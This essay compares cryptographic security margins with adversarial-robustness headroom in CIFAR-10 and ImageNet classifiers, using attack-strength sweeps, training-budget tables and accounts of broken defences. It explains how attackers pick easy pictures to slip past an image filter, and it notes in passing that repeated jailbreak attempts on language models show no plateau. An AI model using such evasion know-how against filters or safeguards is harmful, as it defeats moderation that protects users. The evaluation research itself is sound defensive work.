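Cryptographers consider a cipher broken once an attack doubles a negligible chance of success, whereas a classifier counts as broken only when the attack always works. If an attack success rate of 2⁻¹ is counted as 1 bit of security, the best CIFAR-10 networks now do slightly better than 1 bit. The Bartoldson network fails on 26% of pictures at 8/255, which is 1.9 bits. Scores on the standard test can't go much higher, because a classifier that always agreed with people would reach only 3.3 bits if people would score about 90%, as Bartoldson and colleagues estimate.

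Carlini also asks whether machine learning security is where cryptography was in the 1990s. He answers "Maybe not" and suggests a comparison with the time before Claude Shannon, whose work in the 1940s gave the study of secrecy its mathematical basis. *Attacking Machine Learning Systems* (2023), a post on Bruce Schneier's blog, is more hopeful. It accepts the comparison with the 1990s and adds that cryptography eventually stabilised as people came to understand attack and defence better. Mądry and colleagues compared the attackers in the two fields but did not compare the security margins.

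None of these comparisons shows what in a classifier would correspond to a cipher round. The answers below are arguments based on published measurements, and nobody seems to have tested them as a whole.

### Three candidates for a round

Raising the perturbation budget ε is like removing rounds from a cipher in that both help the attacker. But removing rounds weakens the cipher itself, while raising ε allows the attacker larger perturbations against the same classifier.

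A larger ε would be closer to a stronger threat model in cryptography than to a larger security margin. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Evans, 2019) gives two examples of threat models. In a ciphertext-only attack, an attacker intercepts an encrypted message and tries to read it. In a chosen-plaintext attack, they can also encrypt messages of their choice without knowing the key. Cryptographers usually assume a strong attacker from the start and rely on spare rounds for their margin. Robustness researchers assume a weak attacker, who may change each pixel value by at most 8 steps, and headroom describes what happens if the attacker is stronger.

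Adding rounds to a cipher and raising ε also affect an attack differently. A cipher's key always exists and exhaustive search would find it, so extra rounds can only increase the computation needed to find it. A misclassified picture within the budget may not exist, and raising ε mainly changes whether one does.

One objection to measuring headroom at all is that a result outside the threat model is not a break. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a defence claimed to be robust to ℓ2 perturbations of up to 1.5. Fooling it with ℓ∞ perturbations below 0.1 is useful research, but it does not refute that claim. Fooling a network at 12/255 likewise does not refute a claim of robustness up to 8/255. But cryptographers find reduced-round attacks informative even though they do not break the full cipher.

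In practice, a failure just past the budget is more worrying than a break of a reduced-round cipher. No attacker can make people encrypt their messages with seven-round AES. But an attacker who can change a picture by 8/255 can often change it by 12/255, and would still be attacking the network that people use.

Attack effort, the second candidate, is a closer match for the complexity of a cryptographic attack. Cryptographers hold the number of rounds fixed and ask how much work an attack takes, just as an attack-strength sweep holds ε fixed and increases the number of steps or queries. With enough work, an attack on a cipher always succeeds, whereas the success rate of attacks on a classifier levels off. Language models may be an exception, since nobody has yet observed a plateau for repeated jailbreak attempts.

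The closest counterpart to a cryptographic security margin comes from varying the strength of the defence. To measure the margin, a cryptanalyst attacks a weakened version of the cipher while keeping the attacker's goal and capabilities the same. Researchers can do the same with a defended classifier, and Carlini and colleagues recommend several ways of doing so.

### Attacking a weakened defence

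The method depends on how the defence works:

- **If the defence uses randomness,** fix the random choice at one value and check that the attack succeeds. Then bring the randomness back gradually and check that the success rate starts to fall.
- **If it has several components,** remove the ones that are supposed to provide security and attack what remains. If the network still looks robust, the other components are probably just disrupting the attack.
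- **If it has a protective constant,** set it to a weaker value and show that the network becomes vulnerable.

Carlini and colleagues also advise trying any new attack on networks that others have already broken, or on ones built to be insecure. An attack that never works is easy to design, and it makes every defence look good.

Some robustness researchers propose testing an attack on weakened versions of a defence to check the attack. Cryptanalysts use much the same experiment to measure the defence, by recording the strongest version their attack still breaks, and robustness researchers could do this too. Suppose a defence adds random noise to its calculations, and the best attack works with up to 40% of the specified noise but fails at higher levels. The defence would then have a margin of 60%, in the same sense that AES-128 has a margin of 30%.

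Such a margin is meaningful only if strengthening the defence makes attacks harder. As far as anyone knows, adding rounds to AES does this, but the k-winners-take-all defence made an adversarially trained network easier to fool. Carlini and colleagues also warn that a defence with exponentially many random choices may not be exponentially harder to attack, because an image that fools the network under a moderate number of choices often fools it under new ones too.

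For adversarial training, the constant to lower is the training budget. Sridhar and colleagues in effect ran this test when they trained ResNet-18 networks at different budgets. The attack budget in the table stays at 8/255. The first row shows RobustBench's ordinary network, which has a different design and faced a stronger attack.

| Training budget | Accuracy at 8/255 | Failure rate in bits |
|---|---|---|
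| None | 0.0% | 0 |
| 2/255 | 19.4% | 0.3 |
| 4/255 | 36.2% | 0.6 |
| 8/255 | 48.8% | 1.0 |
| 12/255 | 52.5% | 1.1 |

This table is a classifier's closest equivalent of a reduced-round table. There is a known attack on seven-round AES but no useful one on eight rounds. The classifier's table has no such dividing line, because the attack succeeds on some pictures and fails on others at every training budget. One could create a line by calling a network broken if its accuracy is below, say, 40%. The margin would then run from somewhere between 4/255 and 8/255 up to the training budget in use, but it would depend entirely on the choice of 40%.

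### Broken test sets and unbroken pictures

A cipher has a security margin only if nobody has broken the full version, but that margin can be very small. *CryptanalysisBench* lists an attack on 29 of the 31 rounds of PRESENT-80, a cipher for small devices. The attack takes about 2⁷⁹ operations, which is barely faster than exhaustive search of the 80-bit key, and the full cipher remains unbroken.

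No CIFAR-10 classifier meets this condition on the whole test set. The Bartoldson network misclassifies 6% of the images without an attack and another 20% under attack at 8/255. A cipher would have no security margin if an attacker could recover a quarter of its keys within seconds.

The condition does hold for individual pictures. If a picture's smallest successful perturbation, r(x), is larger than the nominal budget ε, the picture has a margin of

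m(x) = (r(x) − ε) ÷ ε.

In the ten-picture example, six pictures survive at 8/255 on each model. On model A, their margins are 13%, 13%, 25%, 50%, 125% and 213%, with a median of 38%. On model B, the median is 156%. The ratio K(c) from the earlier measurements is the share of surviving pictures with a margin greater than c − 1. The AWP network's K(1.5) of 67% therefore means that two thirds of its surviving pictures have margins above 50%.

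The idea of a margin still makes sense on this view, but the margin is weaker than a cipher's. A cipher's users pick their keys at random, and an attacker has to break whichever key they picked. Someone trying to get a forbidden picture past a filter can often choose among many pictures and will prefer one for which the filter has no margin.

Evans measured how much an attacker gains by choosing which picture to attack. On CIFAR-10, a gradient attack averaged 82 iterations overall but only 3.6 on the 20 easiest pictures. Attackers don't need to know in advance which pictures those are. A simple greedy rule found 20 successful perturbations with 1.22 times the minimum work, while choosing pictures at random took 20 times the minimum. High average robustness past the budget therefore gives little protection against an attacker who needs only one success and can choose the picture.

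Whoever runs the classifier also does not know the margin of a new picture, because calculating r(x) requires the correct label. A certificate does not require it. Suppose an attacker may have altered an incoming picture x′ by up to ε, and a proof shows that the network gives the same label to everything within a distance c of x′. If c is at least ε, the unaltered picture lies within that region, so the attack cannot have changed the label. The excess c − ε is a margin for this picture that does not depend on any attack. The label may still be wrong, because the network may have mislabelled the original too.

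Carlini (2022), in *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*, called certified robustness on ImageNet the result that surprised him most. But certified distances have tended to be far smaller than distances estimated from attacks, so many images that probably have a margin would not be certified as having one.

### Cost and warning

In a good cipher, each additional round makes the best attack much harder. In AES-128, the sixth round adds more to the attack's exponent than the fifth, and the seventh adds more still. In the table of training budgets, by contrast, the failure rate, measured in bits, improves from 0.3 to 1.1 as the budget rises from 2/255 to 12/255, and the last step adds only 0.1. A stronger defence reduces the number of pictures an attacker can exploit, but each step helps less than the one before.

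The work needed to attack each picture doesn't rise steeply. A gradient attack usually takes 1,000 steps or fewer, which an attacker who has the weights can easily run. Adversarial training therefore protects a picture only if it removes the misclassified variants nearby, rather than making them somewhat harder to find.

Users of a cipher also count on attacks advancing gradually. How far users of a classifier can count on this depends on the type of defence. Attacks on adversarially trained networks have improved slowly, as the record of attacks on the public MNIST network shows.

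Other defences have failed all at once. Defensive distillation, an early defence that trains a network on another network's output probabilities, had reduced the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, then fooled distilled networks on 100% of images. They concluded that distillation had worked mostly because of weaknesses in the earlier attacks.

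Carlini describes a more recent case in the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. A defence presented at a leading security conference had 92% accuracy on unmodified CIFAR-10 images, and its developers' own attack increased that accuracy. Carlini reversed the direction of the attack by changing one character in the code, and accuracy fell to 5%.

In *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses*, Carlini (2018) uses a toy cipher to explain why some defences fail. The cipher replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, so anyone can read the message by moving each letter back 13 places. If the designer switches to 14 places, that exact attack stops working, but the cipher is no more secure. A defence that has only withstood older attacks may rely on a similar change. According to the same essay, more than half of the defence papers accepted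 at a major machine learning conference in 2018 made incorrect claims.

Reduced-round attacks give a cipher's users some warning, because researchers usually break many shorter versions before they come close to breaking the full one. A classifier's users rarely get this warning, since few papers report how an attack performs as the defence gets weaker. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues counted one paper that re-examined existing defences for every ten that proposed new ones. A lack of published attacks on a defence may therefore mean only that nobody has tried, which Aumasson considers the worst scenario for a cipher.

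Carlini contrasts this record with that of AES, which he calls "basically perfect" after less than six years of work. He says that after more than six years of work on adversarial examples, researchers were still publishing defences that undergraduates could break. The comparison is a little unfair to adversarially trained networks, whose scores have mostly held up, but it fits many other defences.

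The last premise is that extra rounds also slow down attacks that nobody has invented yet. For a classifier, headroom can help against a new attack that finds smaller perturbations in the norm the developers planned for, and this benefit can be calculated. It can't help against an attack that alters the picture in a way they never considered.

### As slack against better attacks

Suppose a new attack makes every successful perturbation smaller by a fraction s. If the old attack needed a perturbation of size d to fool the network on some picture, the new one needs only (1 − s)d. The picture survives at ε only if (1 − s)d is larger than ε, which is the same as d being larger than ε ÷ (1 − s). The measured accuracy after the improvement is therefore a value on the old curve:

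ρ_new(ε) = ρ_old( ε ÷ (1 − s) ).

If the new attack finds perturbations that are 20% smaller, robust accuracy at 8/255 falls to what the old attack measured at 10/255. For the two ten-picture models, treating the smallest perturbations given earlier as the old attack's results, the scores at 8/255 would be:

| Reduction in perturbation size (s) | Point on the old curve | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
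| 0% | 8/255 | 60% | 60% |
| 20% | 10/255 | 30% | 60% |
| 50% | 16/255 | 20% | 40% |
| 90% | 80/255 | 0% | 0% |

B keeps its full score if the reduction is below 27%, because its weakest surviving picture withstands any perturbation smaller than 11/255. A loses half its score at a 20% reduction. B is therefore the better choice for anyone who expects attacks to improve somewhat, although the two would score equally on a benchmark.

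A real attack improves more on some pictures than on others. If s is the largest reduction on any picture, the formula gives the network's lowest possible score.

#### How much attacks have improved

Carlini and Wagner found adversarial examples 2 to 10 times closer to the original than earlier attacks had, a 50% to 90% reduction in distance. A large part of the improvement came from the choice of loss function. In one comparison on 1,000 cases, replacing the cross-entropy loss, the most common choice until then, with the best alternatives reduced the average ℓ2 distance by 45%, from 2.03 to 1.11.

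No classifier could have a large enough margin for the upper end of this range. To keep its score at 8/255 after a 90% reduction in the perturbation size it can withstand, a CIFAR-10 network would have to start by withstanding 80/255, but noise of 51/255 already makes most of the pictures unrecognisable.

Attack research was young in 2016, and attacks on adversarially trained networks have improved much less since. The 2017 CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had about 46% robust accuracy in their own tests and has 44.04% on RobustBench. Similar networks lose about 4.5 points for each extra 1/255 just past the budget. If this one does too, the two-point drop is equivalent to attacks needing perturbations about 5% smaller. An improvement of that size would not make even model A misclassify any more pictures.

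How much attacks have improved since AutoAttack appeared in 2020 depends on the norm. On the 13 models that Scionis and colleagues kept for testing, their 2026 combination of attacks was no stronger on average than AutoAttack at the nominal ℓ∞ budget. Under ℓ2 it was stronger by 1.5 points on average, and the accuracy of one ImageNet model, I3, fell from 20.3% to 15.5%. Scionis and colleagues suggest that ℓ∞ attacks are close to saturation because researchers have worked on that norm the most.

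These results suggest that thoroughly tested networks need only a few percent of headroom, while a defence with a hidden flaw may need more than any network could provide. Headroom is most useful between these extremes, for instance when a defence is new but its developers have already attacked it seriously, or when researchers have paid little attention to the norm.

The MNIST network is a useful check on the formula because it has almost no margin past its budget. If attacks had found perturbations only 8% smaller, its score at 0.3 would have fallen from 87% to 64%, and with perturbations 14% smaller it would have fallen to 12%. No attack has lowered the score by anything close to this. The attacks at 0.3 were evidently already near the true minimum, so the network hardly needed any margin.

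#### Headroom from a weak attack

An attack that fails to find small adversarial perturbations inflates both the robustness score and the headroom past the budget. For Dong and colleagues' noisy network, switching to an attack that used the network's own gradients reduced the median r(x) by 94%. Someone who had relied on the headroom in the first curve to protect the score against better attacks would have lost both.

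A cipher's margin also depends on known attacks, and a better one can reduce it. But cryptanalysts can check whether attacks become harder, as expected, from five rounds to six to seven. Tests on weakened versions of a classifier's defence could provide a similar check. If an attack fails on a network trained at 1/255 just as it does on one trained at 8/255, its results at 12/255 don't measure the defence's margin.

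### As slack against a misjudged attacker

Headroom might also help if the attack is no better than expected but the attacker exceeds the perturbation budget. If the developers claimed robustness at 8/255 and the attacker uses 12/255, the robustness curve gives the accuracy at 12/255 without extrapolation.

Take a website that uses a classifier to block certain pictures, with human moderators who look at whatever gets through. An attacker has to keep the changes small enough for the moderators not to notice anything odd. Nobody knows exactly where that limit lies, so the nominal budget is a guess. Suppose the developers consider 8/255 and 16/255 equally likely. They should then compare networks by their average accuracy at the two budgets:

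| Network | 8/255 | 16/255 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATES, trained at 8/255 | 49.1% | 14.7% | 31.9% |
| AWP, trained at 8/255 | 50.1% | 19.7% | 34.9% |
| Standard PGD training at 16/255 | 46.7% | 26.7% | 36.7% |

The last network has the lowest score at the nominal budget but the highest average. It gets only 64.9% of unaltered pictures right, compared with 80.5% for AWP, so it would be a poor choice for a website that is rarely attacked. Spare rounds only slow a cipher down, whereas this protection makes the network less accurate even when it isn't under attack.

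Headroom used this way allows for misjudging the size of an attacker's changes, but developers may also misjudge their kind. Evans calls a distance limit a "very unnatural limit on adversary strength." In one of his examples, an attacker may change a malicious PDF file in any way, provided it still does its damage when opened. Inserting one particular piece of a harmless file got 162 of 500 malicious files past a detector. No value of ε describes this attacker, so a robustness curve gives no information about the threat.

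Carlini (2022) also writes, in *Reflecting on "Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks"*, that in many settings where security matters, an attacker can make very large changes to a picture or submit an entirely new one. He explains that researchers study small perturbations because they pose the harder problem for the attacker.

Carlini and colleagues argue that a network that fails against small perturbations will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers, but that one that withstands small perturbations may still fail against those attackers. Low accuracy at 10/255 is therefore a stronger reason to distrust a network than high accuracy is to trust it.

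### As evidence of what the network learned

Training at 8/255 does not include perturbations as large as 12/255. If a network withstands them, it may have learned something more general about the images than its training required. This would help against every kind of attack, including ones that no norm describes.

However, a model should have some headroom even without such learning, because the training loss still rewards a little extra distance past the budget and some pictures are easy to classify. A K(2) of about a third may reflect only these two effects.

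Headroom would count as evidence only if it exceeded what similar networks with the same training budget and score usually have. The AWP network meets this standard to a small degree. It keeps 39% of its robust accuracy when the budget doubles, while ATES, with almost the same score at 8/255, keeps 30%. But AWP training is also more demanding.

A network with more headroom isn't always more robust to other kinds of change. When Sridhar and colleagues raised the training budget from 8/255 to 12/255, their network kept more of its accuracy at large budgets but did worse on pictures with common corruptions such as noise. On MNIST, training at larger budgets can teach a network to ignore changes that turn one digit into another. The resulting headroom comes from wrongly keeping the original label when people would see a different digit.

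A sudden drop in accuracy just past the training budget is easier to interpret than a gradual decline, which is compatible with both a general solution and a narrow one. The sudden drop suggests that the network has learned a trick that works only up to a certain size of change. On MNIST, for example, researchers traced at least part of the network's robustness to brightness thresholds suited to the training attack.

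#### Robustness in other norms

If a network had learned something general, we would expect it to do well in norms it was not trained for. Model C6 of Scionis and colleagues ranks first among the 20 CIFAR-10 models for ℓ∞ across all budgets, but 14th for ℓ1.

A larger ℓ∞ margin would not guarantee protection against ℓ1 attacks. The usual ℓ1 budget of 12 allows an attacker to change 12 of an image's 3,072 values from one end of the scale to the other. Changing even one value that far is a perturbation of ℓ∞ size 1, or 255/255, so a network that withstood every ℓ∞ perturbation up to 100/255 could still fail against it. Similarly, a slide attack on a cipher works equally well however many rounds the designer adds.

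Designers stop slide attacks by making the rounds differ, which takes almost no extra work. The corresponding remedy for a classifier is to train it for several norms, as was done for C9. C9 gets 40.3% of the pictures right at an ℓ1 budget of 12, compared with 7.8% for C6, but only 36.0% at the usual ℓ∞ budget, compared with 66.7% for C6. The two networks may differ in other ways too, so training for more norms may not account for the whole ℓ∞ gap.

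The remedy also requires knowing which norms to cover. *Adversarial Examples and Metrics* (2020) constructs a classification problem that a small classifier can solve robustly if its developers know during training which metric, or measure of distance, limits the attacker's changes. Developers can seldom count on knowing this, because the attacker chooses the method after they release the network.

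Norms are not fully independent in practice, since three of the ImageNet networks were trained only for ℓ∞ and still rank near the top in all four. Their results are better evidence of general learning than any amount of ℓ∞ headroom would be. Carlini and colleagues suggest further tests for defences that are claimed to be general, such as rotating and shifting the pictures or adding increasing random noise. Researchers can try every rotation and shift in turn without using gradients, so gradient masking cannot distort the result. The network must not have been trained on these changes, because the test would then measure only whether it had learned them.
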